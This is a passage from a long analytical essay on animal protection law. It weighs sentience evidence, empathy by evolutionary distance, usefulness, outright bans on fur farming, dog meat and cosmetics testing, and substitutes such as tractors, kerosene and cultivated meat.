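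The team drew on more than 300 studies and applied eight criteria. Some concern anatomy, such as whether the animal has nociceptors (nerve cells that respond to damage) and brain regions that combine information from different senses. Others concern behaviour, including how the animal responds to injury and to painkillers. The behavioural criteria matter because an animal can pull away from something sharp by reflex, without feeling anything. If a painkiller changes how the animal tends a wound, pain becomes a more likely explanation.

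Birch and colleagues found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. They recommended that British welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including species that scientists have studied much less.

On the day the review came out, ministers extended a bill then before Parliament to cover both groups (LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021)). Lord Goldsmith, the minister responsible, said the science was the reason, according to a journal notice of the review. The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation.

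Jowitt (2022) explains in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* that the Act has only six sections and that its main purpose is to create an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee can report on whether the government has properly considered how a policy might harm animals' welfare, and can recommend what the government should do. The minister must respond in Parliament within three months but does not have to follow the advice.

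The Act places no duty on anyone who catches, sells or cooks an animal. A chef does not break it by dropping a live lobster into boiling water, nor does a trawler crew by leaving octopuses to suffocate on deck. But if ministers wrote a new fisheries policy, the committee could ask whether they had considered its effect on octopuses.

### Empathy and evolutionary distance

If people protect the animals they feel for, it helps to know which animals those are. In late 2018, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre showed 3,509 people pairs of photographs online for their study *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (2019). They analysed the answers of 2,347 participants, all adults of European nationality whose choices were reasonably consistent. The photographs showed 52 species, including humans, four plants and a fungus.

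Each person judged 22 pairs of organisms and answered the same question about every pair. About half chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand. The rest chose the one they would save first if both were in danger of death. A species' score was the proportion of its pairings in which people chose it.

Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91 and fell with the time since a species and humans last shared an ancestor. On the fitted curve, the score falls by about 0.11 over the first 100 million years of separation. It stops falling at around 611 million years, and lampreys, insects, molluscs and plants are all more distant from humans than that. Compassion scores, which came from the question about saving a life, fell more slowly, by about 0.07 over the first 100 million years. The two sets of scores were closely correlated (0.87).

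People were much less willing to save a tick than its place on the evolutionary tree would predict, perhaps because ticks are parasites. People were more willing than predicted to save an oak or a great white shark. Sharks can be dangerous too, but sharks and oaks are both large, and earlier research found that people tend to prefer bigger animals.

Miralles and colleagues think people respond to visible features they share with an animal, such as a head with eyes and a mouth, and that kinship matters because closer relatives of humans tend to share more of these features. But the study used photographs, which could show little else. It also made people choose between two animals, so it measured which one they preferred, not what they would give up for either.

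Scores declined gradually across the boundary between vertebrates and invertebrates, but the laws have sharp cutoffs. The American Act covers only warm-blooded animals, and Britain's cruelty law covers vertebrates. Empathy might explain why both laws favour mammals, but not why the American one excludes mice. Mice are slightly more closely related to humans than dogs are, because rodents and primates belong to the same branch of mammals and dogs belong to another.

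### Pigs and dogs

Pigs and dogs belong to the same branch, so they are equally distant relatives of humans, and few scientists doubt that both feel pain. Any difference in how the law treats them must therefore come mostly from something other than kinship or evidence of sentience. Appearance is harder to rule out as a cause, because people have bred dogs to appeal to humans. Miralles and colleagues excluded domestic species from their study for this reason.

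The American Act covers all dogs, including those kept for hunting, security or breeding. It covers a pig in a heart experiment but not a pig on a farm, though both can suffer equally and differ only in how people use them. Covering laboratory pigs, of which there were 45,000 in 2024, means inspecting places the government already visits, while covering farm pigs would mean regulating the pork industry.

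Farm pigs are also unfamiliar to most people, so this comparison cannot separate familiarity from usefulness. Laboratories allow a better comparison, because scientists can use either dogs or pigs in some heart and surgical research. Donnelly reports that dog use has declined since 1984 while the use of several livestock species has grown. He attributes this partly to public and regulatory pressure over dogs and partly to livestock being better models for some purposes. So familiarity seems to protect dogs even where they are useful, and some of the harm falls on pigs instead.

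Familiarity probably helps an animal most when people have learned to see it as an individual. Mice live in people's houses, and some people keep them as pets, but others set traps for them, so familiarity alone is not enough. Ragusa (2025) argues in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people often feel more compassion for octopuses once they learn how intelligent the animals are.

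| Animal | Kinship with humans | Evidence of sentience | Use at stake | Familiarity | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Among the closest living relatives | Very strong | 53 NIH projects in 2011 | Zoos and films | NIH ended invasive research and retires its chimpanzees |
| Dog | Moderate | Very strong | Some medical research | Lives in many homes | US Act covers all dogs |
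| Pig | Same as a dog | Very strong | Pork and some medical research | Few people meet one | US Act covers it in a laboratory, not on a farm |
| Mouse | Slightly closer than a dog | Very strong | Most experiments on mammals | Both pet and pest | US Act excludes it if bred for research |
| Octopus | Very distant | Very strong | Seafood and some research | Aquariums and films | UK committee can ask ministers about it |
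| Crab | Very distant | Strong | Seafood | Mostly as food | UK committee can ask ministers about it |

Usefulness to humans seems to best explain the differences in legal protection among these six animals. Evidence of sentience is about equally strong for all four mammals, so it can't explain why the law treats them differently. If kinship to humans were the reason, the mouse would get more protection than the dog. But usefulness alone would not predict the chimpanzees' sanctuary or the pressure to stop experimenting on dogs.

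### Did evidence override likeness?

The British case is the best evidence that scientific evidence can lead to legal protection for an animal very unlike humans. Octopuses and crabs are so distantly related to us that they fall in the flat part of the empathy curve. Large eyes and a reputation for cleverness may have helped octopuses, but Parliament also included lobsters, which appeal to people much less. Ministers changed the bill as soon as they had the review, which strongly suggests that its findings influenced them.

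However, the change cost almost nothing, because nobody had to stop fishing or buy new equipment. The Act therefore doesn't show what Parliament would do if the evidence supported an expensive reform.

The review's recommendation to cover these animals under the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* would be a harder test, because it could put a cook at risk of prosecution for boiling a lobster alive, which the Sentience Act did not do. The change still would not affect trawling, because the 2006 Act exempts anything that happens in the normal course of fishing.

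A bill in the US Congress would extend the Animal Welfare Act to cephalopods and fish, according to CongressDocket's unofficial summary, *Including reptiles and fish as animals under Animal Welfare Act*. The act would still exclude farmed animals, and mice, rats and birds bred for research. If the bill passed, government vets would inspect octopuses in American laboratories but still not inspect mice bred for research.

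## Fur, dog meat and cosmetics: uses that were banned outright

British ministers recognised lobsters as sentient without stopping anyone from catching them, but other legislators have banned some uses of animals outright. Most EU countries have banned fur farming, the EU has banned animal tests for cosmetics, and South Korea has outlawed the dog meat trade. These bans are evidence against the claim that compassion for animals only ever leads to regulation. Legislators may ban a use only once it has become marginal, or they may think some purposes are too trivial to justify killing an animal.

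### The British ban on fur farms

British fur farms mostly kept mink, small predators related to weasels. In *Fur Farming*, a 1993 House of Commons motion, Elliot Morley counted 14 licensed mink farms and called for the government to phase them out. His Labour Party came to power in 1997 with a pledge to ban fur farming, and he became the junior minister who took the bill through the Commons. By then 11 to 13 farms remained. They produced up to 100,000 skins a year, according to WordDisk's *Fur Farming (Prohibition) Act 2000*.

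Baroness Hayman, the minister in the Lords, put the government's case in a debate recorded by Hansard (2000): "Animal life should not be destroyed in the absence of a sufficient justification." She did not think fur provided one. This principle is about killing, not suffering, so a farmer who kept mink in excellent cages and killed them painlessly would still break the new law.

Opponents thought the moral argument was a fallback. Len Kelsall, chair of the Fur Breeders Association, claimed that the agriculture ministry's vets had found nothing wrong on the farms and that ministers then switched their argument from welfare to morality (FWi's *Fur farmers face uncertain future* (2000)). In the Lords' last debate on the bill, one peer said that farmers breed cows and sheep for food but mink "simply for cosmetic use". According to Hansard, Lord Monson called the bill "shot through with double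 standards".

The *Fur Farming (Prohibition) Act 2000* made it a crime in England and Wales to keep animals solely or primarily for slaughter for their fur, with fines of up to £20,000. The ban took effect in January 2003, and the Act required the government to compensate English farmers for lost income and other costs. FWi's *Fur farmers demand 7.5m pay-off* (2000) reports that ministers had proposed £1.5 million in total, while the farmers wanted £7.5 million, or more than half a million pounds per farm. The English compensation scheme did not begin until August 2004, twenty months after the ban (*The Fur Farming (Compensation Scheme) (England) Order 2004*).

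Shops could keep selling fur. An objector told the Northern Ireland Assembly that British fur sales had risen by well over 30% in the season before the ban passed. In 2016 Britain imported £55.6 million worth of fur, according to *banning the fur trade* (Eagle, 2018), a post by the MP who had introduced an earlier version of the ban. British governments have still not banned imports. Humane World for Animals blames this partly on trade talks with the EU in *The Animal Welfare Strategy*.

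### How fur bans spread

Scotland and Northern Ireland had no known fur farms, but both soon passed their own bans to stop farms from moving there. Each new ban gives the remaining countries more reason to worry that farms will move to them, and a country without farms loses almost nothing by banning them.

Bulgaria's parliament voted unanimously in November 2026 to ban breeding animals for fur. The country's last fur farm, with room for about 130,000 mink, had closed in early 2025, and the bill's sponsor said he wanted to keep foreign producers out (Fakti.bg, *Parliament bans the breeding of animals for fur*). Invisible Animals, which had filmed inside the farm, welcomed the law but told Сега that it is easy to ban something that doesn't exist (*Парламентът забрани развъждането на животни за ценни кожи*). It said the real test would be a ban on cages for calves.

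Poland's ban is much harder to dismiss, because the country was the EU's largest fur producer when it passed the ban at the end of 2025. Farmers have until the end of 2033 to close. Care2's petition *Poland Finally Banned Fur Farms* says that campaigners needed seven attempts and claims that more than two thirds of Poles supported a ban.

Even so, the Polish industry was part of a collapsing market. The Brussels Times' *The real cost of fur*, an article by a supporter of an EU ban, cites an economist's estimate that the number of fur farms in the EU fell by 73% in a decade, the number of pelts by 86% and sales revenue by 92%. Farms moving between member states would not explain such a large fall across the EU. The figures don't measure how much production moved outside the EU.

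Denmark was once the world's leading exporter of mink pelts. In November 2020 its government ordered farmers to kill all of the country's mink, more than 15 million, because it feared the animals would spread a mutated coronavirus to people. The order had no legal basis, and the state had to pay the farmers heavy compensation. Few farmers resumed when mink farming became legal again in 2023. By October 2026 there were seven farms, with about 15,000 mink in total.

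The EU then listed mink as an invasive species, which makes farming them illegal from 7 August 2027. Denmark voted against this in 2025, and its government planned to seek an exemption. A new government dropped the plan in October 2026, so the last Danish farms must close by August 2029. The minister responsible said an industry should not continue just because it has existed for a long time (Rhein-Zeitung's *Keine Ausnahme von EU-Verbot* (2026)). An EU-wide end to mink farming may therefore come from a law meant to protect native wildlife, not from concern for mink.

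Finland still has a sizeable fur industry and is the only country to have applied for an exemption. The application covers 134 mink farms, according to a press release from the campaign group Animalia, *Suomi perustelee minkkitarhauksen poikkeuslupaa harhaanjohtavilla luvuilla* (2026), which argues that the government exaggerates the industry's importance. Finland exported €119 million worth of its own fur in 2024, but the application gives €301 million, which includes foreign pelts sold through Finland. More than 100,000 Finns signed a citizens' initiative for a ban, but three years later it is still in a parliamentary committee (Eläinoikeusakatemia's *740 eläinlääkäriä vaatii turkistarhauskieltoa* (2026)).

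### The Fur Free Europe petition

In 2023 a European citizens' initiative called Fur Free Europe collected over 1.5 million signatures for a ban on fur farms and on the sale of farmed fur, including imports. In July 2025 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that the cages used on fur farms cannot meet the animals' needs.

Euractiv's *Des députés européens montent au créneau pour faire interdire les élevages* (2026) reports that the European Commission had promised to answer by March 2026 but had announced nothing six months later. A leaked document described welfare rules for each species as the "most appropriate follow-up" and mentioned the economic effects on regions that still produce fur (The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency*). Denmark, Finland, Greece and Spain reportedly opposed a ban, though that was before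 Denmark gave up its own fur farms.

If the Commission chooses welfare rules, it will be regulating an industry that most member states have already judged unacceptable. In July 2026, EU governments exempted imports of some Russian sable fur from sanctions because certain European producers depended on it (Fakti.bg's *Christian Vigenin*).

### South Korea's dog meat law

South Korea's parliament voted unanimously in January 2024 to end the dog meat trade. From 7 February 2027, anyone who slaughters a dog for food faces up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. Breeding dogs for food, or distributing or selling their meat, can bring two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won. The law does not appear to punish people who eat dog meat.

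In a survey of 2,000 South Koreans released just before the ban passed, nearly 95% had not eaten dog meat in the previous year and more than 80% supported a ban, according to The Straits Times' *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (2026). Pet ownership had risen, and the remaining customers were mostly old. One woman who had sold dog stew in Seoul for 45 years said her trade had fallen to a third of its former level (Teo (2026), in *South Korea’s dog meat restaurants face their final ‘dog days’*). Kim Keon Hee, the president's wife, also publicly backed a ban.

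The trade association claims over 10 million consumers, about four times as many as the survey implies, according to Point.md's *În Coreea de Sud intră în vigoare interdicția de a consuma carne*. It also estimates that the industry has about a million workers. The law affected some 5,600 businesses, so they would have to average about 180 workers each, which is hard to believe of small farms and stew shops.

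Still, the dog meat industry was much larger than British mink farming, with 1,537 registered farms and 468,000 dogs in 2024. By 21 September 2026, 198 farms and about 7,600 dogs remained, and closures were 30% ahead of the government's expectations (Ko, 2026, in *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*).

Compensation probably explains much of this speed. Farmers who closed in the first six months received 600,000 won per dog, and the rate fell in stages to 225,000 won for the last to close. The government also helps farmers switch to other livestock.

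Of about 394,000 dogs from closed farms, only 623 were adopted, according to government data summarised in 蕃新聞's *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Farmers sold about 381,000 for slaughter or into the trade. Another 9,358 went to other farms and 498 to public shelters. So many farmers sold at once in mid-2025 that the price of a dog fell to between 50,000 and 80,000 won, at most about a third of the lowest compensation rate.

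The scheme encouraged these sales. Local governments paid for a closure only after checking that no dogs remained, and officials said they could not confiscate or buy the dogs unless the farmers gave up ownership. Francione's property argument fits this part well. Parliament could end the industry, but the dogs already in it were still private property, and their owners could sell them for slaughter.

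Many restaurants replaced dog stew with black goat stew, another traditional health food. Owners say the goat stew does not make up for the lost sales, but the ban may still increase the number of goats slaughtered.

### Animal tests for cosmetics

The EU banned animal tests on finished cosmetics in 2004 and on their ingredients in March 2009. It also banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals after those dates, even if companies ran the tests abroad. Until March 2013, the sales ban did not cover tests for the most complex effects, such as harm to fertility or harm from months of repeated exposure.

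Scientists still had no full replacement for these tests in 2013, but the European Commission kept the deadline. Regulators of medicines and chemicals rarely give up a test before it has a full replacement. The EU accepted that cosmetics companies might have to do without some new ingredients, but they could still use thousands of existing ones, so shoppers would hardly notice.

The ban also ended relatively little testing. The Commission counted about 9,000 animals used for cosmetics in 2004 and 344 in 2009, when EU laboratories used around 12 million animals a year. Even the 2004 figure is less than 0.1% of the total.

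Some animal tests on cosmetic ingredients continue under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, which requires companies to show that the substances they make or import are safe, including for factory workers. Sometimes the only accepted evidence comes from animals. The European Chemicals Agency ordered such tests on two sunscreen ingredients made by the German company Symrise, although both were used only in cosmetics. Symrise argued that the cosmetics ban protected it, but the EU's General Court ruled against the company in 2023. In 2021, Jean Knight, Costanza Rovida and colleagues searched the REACH registrations and found 419 chemicals with no declared use except cosmetics. Companies had completed new animal tests on 63 of them after the ban. The petition that led to the European Commission's 2026 roadmap on chemical testing called on the Commission to close this gap.

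Companies could also test abroad. Until 2021 China required animal tests for most imported cosmetics. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that a company could not use results from such tests to prove a product's safety in Europe. The company could still sell the same product in both markets if its European safety file relied on other evidence.

### Marginal uses or trivial purposes?

| | Fur farming in Britain | Dog meat in South Korea | Cosmetics tests in the EU |
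|---|---|---|---|
| Size before the ban | 11 to 13 farms | 1,537 farms, 468,000 dogs | About 9,000 animals in 2004 |
| People using the product | No firm figure, but sales were reportedly rising | About 5% in the previous year | Nearly everyone |
| Substitutes | Imported fur, fake fur, other fabrics | Goat stew and other meat | Existing ingredients, tests without animals |
| Compensation | For farmers' lost income and other losses | 225,000 to 600,000 won per dog for farmers | None |
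| What continued | Fur imports | Legal sales end in February 2027 | Some tests under chemicals law or abroad |

The timing supports the view that countries ban a use when it is already marginal. Denmark opposed ending mink farming until it had seven farms left. Finland, where the owners of 134 mink farms hope to continue, still opposes it. The American government gave up invasive chimpanzee research once it had little need for such research, though nobody thought its purpose was trivial.

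Poland and South Korea fit less well, because their fur and dog meat industries involved hundreds of thousands of animals and thousands of businesses. A defender of this view can still call both industries marginal, since fur was collapsing across Europe and few Koreans ate dog, but almost any industry that loses a vote will look weak afterwards. The British case also shows that only production has to be marginal, since Parliament closed about a dozen farms while people went on buying imported fur.

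Marginality also doesn't explain why legislators act at all, since they could have left a dying industry alone or required better cages, as the Commission may do. Hayman's argument explains why they chose a ban, because if the purpose cannot justify the killing, better cages cannot make it acceptable. Bulgaria's law also distinguishes by purpose. Fakti.bg's *Ban on Fur Farms Goes to Second Reading* notes that the law exempts fur from animals raised for meat, so a farmer who raises rabbits for food may sell their skins. The cosmetics ban is also good evidence for a moral limit, because the EU imposed it before scientists had replaced every animal test.

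South Korea's ban on dog meat is poor evidence that uses are banned because they are trivial. Dog stew is no more trivial than goat stew, which is still allowed there. The main change was in how Koreans saw dogs.

People also seem more willing to call a purpose trivial when they don't share it. Most people can live without bacon as easily as without mink, but far more of them eat bacon than wear mink. So a popular pastime would be a better test of the moral explanation than another fur ban. Recreational anglers hook fish for fun and often throw them back. Britain banned mink farms on moral grounds, but its main animal welfare law exempts normal fishing.

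## Horses, whales and cultivated meat: uses ended by substitutes

Farmers gave up ploughing with horses because tractors did the work faster and for less money. No American legislature banned it. Machines that sex eggs and laboratory tests on human cells are substitutes too, but governments largely decide how fast they spread. Buyers had much more influence over how fast substitutes replaced farm horses and whale oil, and the results were very different.

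### Working horses

The United States had 21.2 million horses in 1900, according to census figures reprinted in Roberts's *Number And Value Of Horses*. Nearly 3 million were kept away from farms, many in towns, where cars and lorries later took over their work. On farms, horse numbers began to fall in 1915 and mule numbers in 1925 (*Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944). The agricultural economist Csorba tracked the decline for the US Department of Agriculture in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959).

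| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Average fall per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 3% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 3% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 6% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 10% |

The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026). A 1943 study in the South found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the per-acre operating cost of some jobs by up to half.

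Even so, the change took forty years. Tractors first replaced the large teams that pulled heavy machines. Farmers kept using horses and mules for lighter jobs, such as planting and weeding between rows, until they could buy more versatile tractors. Many small cotton and tobacco farms couldn't afford a tractor. According to Ellenberg's *Mule South to Tractor South* (2007), people commonly expected mules to remain important in the South for a long time, but their numbers plummeted after the Second World War. By 1956 only about a third of American farms used a horse or mule for even one day of farm work, and most of those used one for fewer than ten days.

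Some of the animals became pet food. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million horses and mules that federally inspected plants slaughtered for animal food between 1940 and 1958. He calculated that the year's slaughter was 6% of the animals "disappearing" from farms in 1940 and 49% in 1956. However, he measured disappearance by the net fall in the population. Farmers were still breeding some foals, so more animals left farms than he counted, and the true share that became pet food was lower.

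The number of horses probably fell mostly because farmers bred fewer foals, not because they slaughtered horses. If a horse lives for about twenty years, roughly 5% of a population of constant size dies each year. The American horse population fell by only 3% a year between 1920 and 1940, so farmers could have caused the whole decline by breeding less, without killing any horses early. Mule numbers could fall even more easily, because mules are sterile, according to HistoryNet, and new ones are born only if people keep mating horses with donkeys.

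Tractors could not replace horses for riding. According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the total number of American horses, mules and donkeys reached its low point in the 1970s and then slowly recovered.

### Did petroleum save the whales?

In the early nineteenth century, people burned whale oil in lamps and used it to lubricate machines. Drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859, and cheap kerosene soon replaced whale oil in lamps. In 1861, Vanity Fair printed a cartoon of whales holding a ball in honour of the oil wells. *The whale oil myth surfaces again* (Environmental History, 2022) collects modern versions of the story that petroleum saved the whales, including a suggestion that every Greenpeace office should hang a picture of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller.

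The story is roughly right about lamps, though other fuels also helped replace whale oil. Messinger and Trembath write in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* that by the 1860s, sperm whale catches had already been falling for about two decades, partly because Americans were switching to lard oil and gas made from coal.

The sociologist Richard York argued in a 2017 essay that petroleum did not save the whales, because fossil fuels powered a much larger slaughter in the twentieth century. Resilience, a website that summarises his argument, reports that crews on sailing ships killed about 300,000 sperm whales between 1712 and 1899. Industrial whalers killed as many between 1900 and 1962, and as many again by 1972. Counting all species, they killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) found that Soviet fleets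 killed 534,204 whales and left a third of them out of their reports to the international whaling authorities.

Whalers in rowing boats had mostly left blue and fin whales alone, because they swim fast and sink when they die. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *Modern Whaling*, describe a harpooned blue whale that towed three boats and a 340-ton steamship for fourteen hours before it escaped. In 1868 the Norwegian Svend Foyn successfully hunted these species from a small steamship, using a cannon that fired an explosive harpoon and a winch that kept the dead whale from sinking. In the 1920s, whalers began hauling whole carcasses up a ramp onto factory ships and processing them at sea, which also freed the whalers from British rules on land. The Antarctic catch rose from 10,488 whales in 1925 to 40,201 in 1931.

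Very little of this oil went into lamps. Early in the twentieth century, manufacturers began to use hydrogenation, which turned liquid whale oil into solid fat and removed its fishy smell and taste. Makers of soap and margarine then bought the oil in bulk. Between 1932 and 1936 it made up 37% of British margarine. Fielding quotes the historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey, who explained that demand survived petroleum because "human beings couldn't eat petroleum".

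York's evidence refutes the claim that petroleum ended whaling. Petroleum may still have helped whales, though, since without kerosene whalers might have hunted them for lamp oil as well as for margarine.

### What ended most whaling

International rules long failed to protect whales. The main whaling nations formed the International Whaling Commission in 1946, but any member could exempt itself from a rule by objecting to it. In 1954 a single Dutch objection defeated a plan to protect blue whales in part of the Antarctic. The commission also set quotas in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales or six sei whales. Whalers therefore killed blue whales as long as they could find them, then fin whales, then sei whales.

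The prospect of tighter limits may even have increased the killing of whales. According to The New Republic, York argues that owners who had already paid for ships wanted to catch as many whales as possible before the law stopped them.

Total catches peaked in the early 1960s, when whales were becoming too scarce to hunt cheaply. The commission gave blue whales full protection in 1965, adopted a quota for each species in 1970, and voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. Meanwhile, public opposition grew, and one country after another stopped whaling.

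Messinger and Trembath, who write for a group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, think substitutes made these bans possible. They cite a 1971 industry meeting where lubricant makers said they could replace sperm oil at a similar price and quality. The United States passed its main law protecting whales and other sea mammals the following year.

This is fairly good evidence about lubricants, although companies may have looked for substitutes because they expected a ban. It is much weaker evidence about food, because sperm oil is a kind of wax that manufacturers cannot hydrogenate, and Davis and colleagues describe its market as entirely separate from the market for other whale oil. A new lubricant therefore could not have saved the blue and fin whales whose oil was made into margarine.

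Scarcity was probably the biggest reason the catch fell, while law and public opinion did more to keep it down afterwards. Without the suspension, companies could have resumed whaling as the whales recovered, and Norway did resume in 1992.

### Meat without the animal

Plant-based meat imitates the taste and texture of meat with protein from plants such as peas. Cultivated meat is real animal tissue that companies grow from an animal's cells by feeding them nutrients in a controlled environment. Flynn (2026), in *Sunday Edition*, recalls that Winston Churchill predicted something like it 95 years ago, when he wrote of the "absurdity" of growing a whole chicken to eat the breast or wing. Some producers have fed the cells serum from the blood of unborn calves, so cultivated meat has not always been free of animal products.

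Plant-based meat has been in ordinary shops for years, but American sales fell after peaking around 2021 and account for only about 1% of the retail meat market. Cultivated meat has hardly reached shops. Singapore was the first country to approve it, in 2020, and Australia approved cultivated quail in 2025. The United States authorised chicken from two Californian companies in 2023, and two restaurants briefly served it. According to Ojo's *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat*, nobody was producing cultivated meat for sale in the country by April 2026.

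The price of cultivated meat is hard to estimate because so little is on sale. In *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves*, Opeyemi describes a one-day sale in November 2025 at a shop in Berkeley, California, where eight meatballs made of plant protein mixed with cultivated pork fat cost $13.99. A meat scientist at South Dakota State University told News From The States that companies were still trying to make their products affordable.

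A lower price may not be enough. In *If you build it, will they eat it?* (2018), the economist Peter Slade asked people to choose between burgers at various prices and told them the burgers all tasted the same. At equal prices, 65% would have bought beef, 21% the plant-based burger and 11% the cultivated one. Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk (2020) ran a similar survey of more than 1,800 Americans, without telling them that the products tasted alike. At equal prices, 72% of those who chose a product picked farmed beef and 5% picked cultivated meat. Adding brand names raised beef's share to 80%.

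These choices were hypothetical, and hardly anyone in either survey could have tasted cultivated meat. People may come to like it once they know it. But the results suggest that most shoppers would not switch at first, even if the substitute cost no more.

### Bans on the substitute

Eight American states have banned the sale of cultivated meat. Florida and Alabama acted first, in 2024. Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, and South Dakota in 2026. The bans in Indiana and Texas expire in 2027, and South Dakota's runs until June 2031. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023.

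Florida's officials presented their ban as protection for farmers. Reason's *A Federal Judge Greenlights a Lawsuit* quotes Governor Ron DeSantis as saying, "We will save our beef." Upside Foods, one of the two Californian companies, sued. Its lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2025) say that agricultural interests lobbied for the bans. The company's chief executive insists that it wants to compete with conventional meat, not replace it.

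In March 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Upside Foods' argument that federal poultry law overrides Florida's ban on cultivated meat. The judge compared the ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat (Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026)). By this reasoning, a state that can ban a food because of how people treat the animals can also ban a food that needs no slaughter. The trial judge let Upside go ahead with another claim, that Florida is unconstitutionally shielding its farmers from out-of-state competitors. He noted that the ban might not benefit Florida's meat industry at all (DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026)).

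Some ranchers oppose these bans (Scott-Reid, 2025, *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*). South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden, vetoed a permanent ban, arguing that the state should not prohibit a lawful, federally regulated food, though he said he would not eat it himself (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*). He signed a five-year ban instead, after talking to producers and others.

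### When a substitute ends a use

A substitute first has to be cheaper or better for the buyer. Tractors were both, at least on larger farms. Cultivated meat is neither yet, and the burger surveys suggest that beef would keep most of the market even if a substitute matched its price and taste. A substitute would probably have to be clearly cheaper or tastier to end livestock farming by competition alone.

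The substitute must also cover most of the animal's uses, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Tractors eventually covered nearly all farm work. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, but whalers found new customers and whaling grew. Cattle also have several uses, so if plant-based mince replaced most beef mince, farmers could still raise them for steak, milk and leather, and sell the leftover mince cheaply enough to win back some buyers.

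Finally, the substitute has to survive political resistance from producers. Resistance was less of a problem for tractors because horse owners often bought the tractors themselves and gained from the change. A rancher gains nothing when shoppers switch to cultivated meat. European butter producers were in a similar position in the 1930s, and governments protected them by discouraging people from making and eating margarine. This could have helped whales, since margarine contained so much whale oil. But Germany also wanted to save foreign currency, so it acquired its own whaling fleet.

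A substitute that falls short of these conditions can still matter. Gleckel, Brosofsky and Leahy (2024) argue in *A New Age of Animal Law* that substitutes make demand for animal products more elastic, meaning that buyers react more strongly to price changes. Suppose a welfare law raises the price of chicken by 10%. Shoppers might buy 5% less if they have no good alternative and 15% less if they do, in which case the same law would spare three times as many chickens from being raised. The three lawyers are abolitionists, and they see this as a reason to support some welfare reforms they would once have opposed.

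### Compassion and the animals' own interests

Csorba attributes the decline of farm horses to speed, cost, larger farms and more specialised farming, and does not mention concern for the horses. Farmers did not have to stop caring about their animals before replacing them. HistoryNet describes men who talked more to their mules than to their mates. People can stop using an animal without any change in how they feel about it, and those who pity an animal can keep using it for centuries if they have no substitute.

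Ending a use does not necessarily help the animals. Tractors spared some horses years of hard work, but they also gave farmers less reason to feed old horses, which could go to pet-food plants. If the horses that farmers never bred would have had good lives, their absence is a loss on Singer's total view, but the prior-existence view does not count them.

Whales gained more clearly, because they are wild and breed without anyone's help. By the 1990s, eastern Pacific gray whales had fully recovered, and Davis and colleagues thought blue and humpback whales were recovering slowly.

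If cultivated meat replaced farmed chicken, broilers would disappear from farms much as working horses did when engines replaced them. Hatcheries would stop producing them, and because broilers live for only about five weeks, the sheds could be empty within two months. Farmers wouldn't need to find homes for any birds, since the last flocks could be slaughtered at the usual age.

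## What the cases share, and whether regulation leads to abolition

American farmers gave up working horses because tractors were cheaper, while many European egg farmers gave up barren cages because the law required it. The table compares all nine cases.

| Case | Suffering reduced | Cost to the users | Use | Killing | What tipped the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty law | Dehorning in England, but few customary practices | Up to 40 shillings an ox | Kept | Exempt if humane | Nearly all English farmers already managed without dehorning |
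| Animal experiments | Severe uses in the EU and Norway fell 28% in five years | Low where another test works, otherwise lost knowledge | Kept, apart from some tests | Not graded as a harm | Regulators accepted other methods |
| Laying hens | Barren cages gone, enriched cages may follow | About 2.4 euro cents a dozen for leaving cages | Kept | Not addressed | Petitions, votes and supermarket promises |
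| Meat chickens | Unclear per bird, and there are more birds | Low for crowding limits, about 18% of production costs for a slower breed | Kept | Not addressed | Ministers limited crowding but not growth rate |
| Slaughter | Some, but pigs still gasp in carbon dioxide | About 1.2 pence per kilogram of pork, at most, to replace the gas | Kept | Method only | A campaign and gas shortages preceded the British proposal |
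| Male chicks | Little, because death is quick | 0.1 to 1.15 euro cents an egg | Egg farming kept | Banned after hatching in Germany | Machines that sex eggs |
| Chimpanzees, octopuses and mice | Much for chimpanzees, little for the others | Very low for chimpanzees | Ended only for invasive chimpanzee research | Chimpanzees retire | Little scientific need, and likeness to people |
| Fur, dog meat and cosmetics tests | Much, where farms or tests stopped | Low for the public, high for some producers | Banned, with gaps | Ends with the use, often after a last slaughter | Few people depended on the use |
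| Horses, whales and meat | A side effect | Tractors saved money | Farm work and most whaling ended, livestock farming kept | Addressed only for whales | Tractors for horses, scarcity for whales |

Most of the adopted changes cost the public very little. South Korea's dog farmers and England's mink farmers had much more to lose, and their governments compensated them. The EU has not adopted a limit on how fast chickens may grow, which would cost far more than a ban on cages. Most of the laws also either do not restrict killing or regulate only the method.

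### A simple model of sympathy and cost

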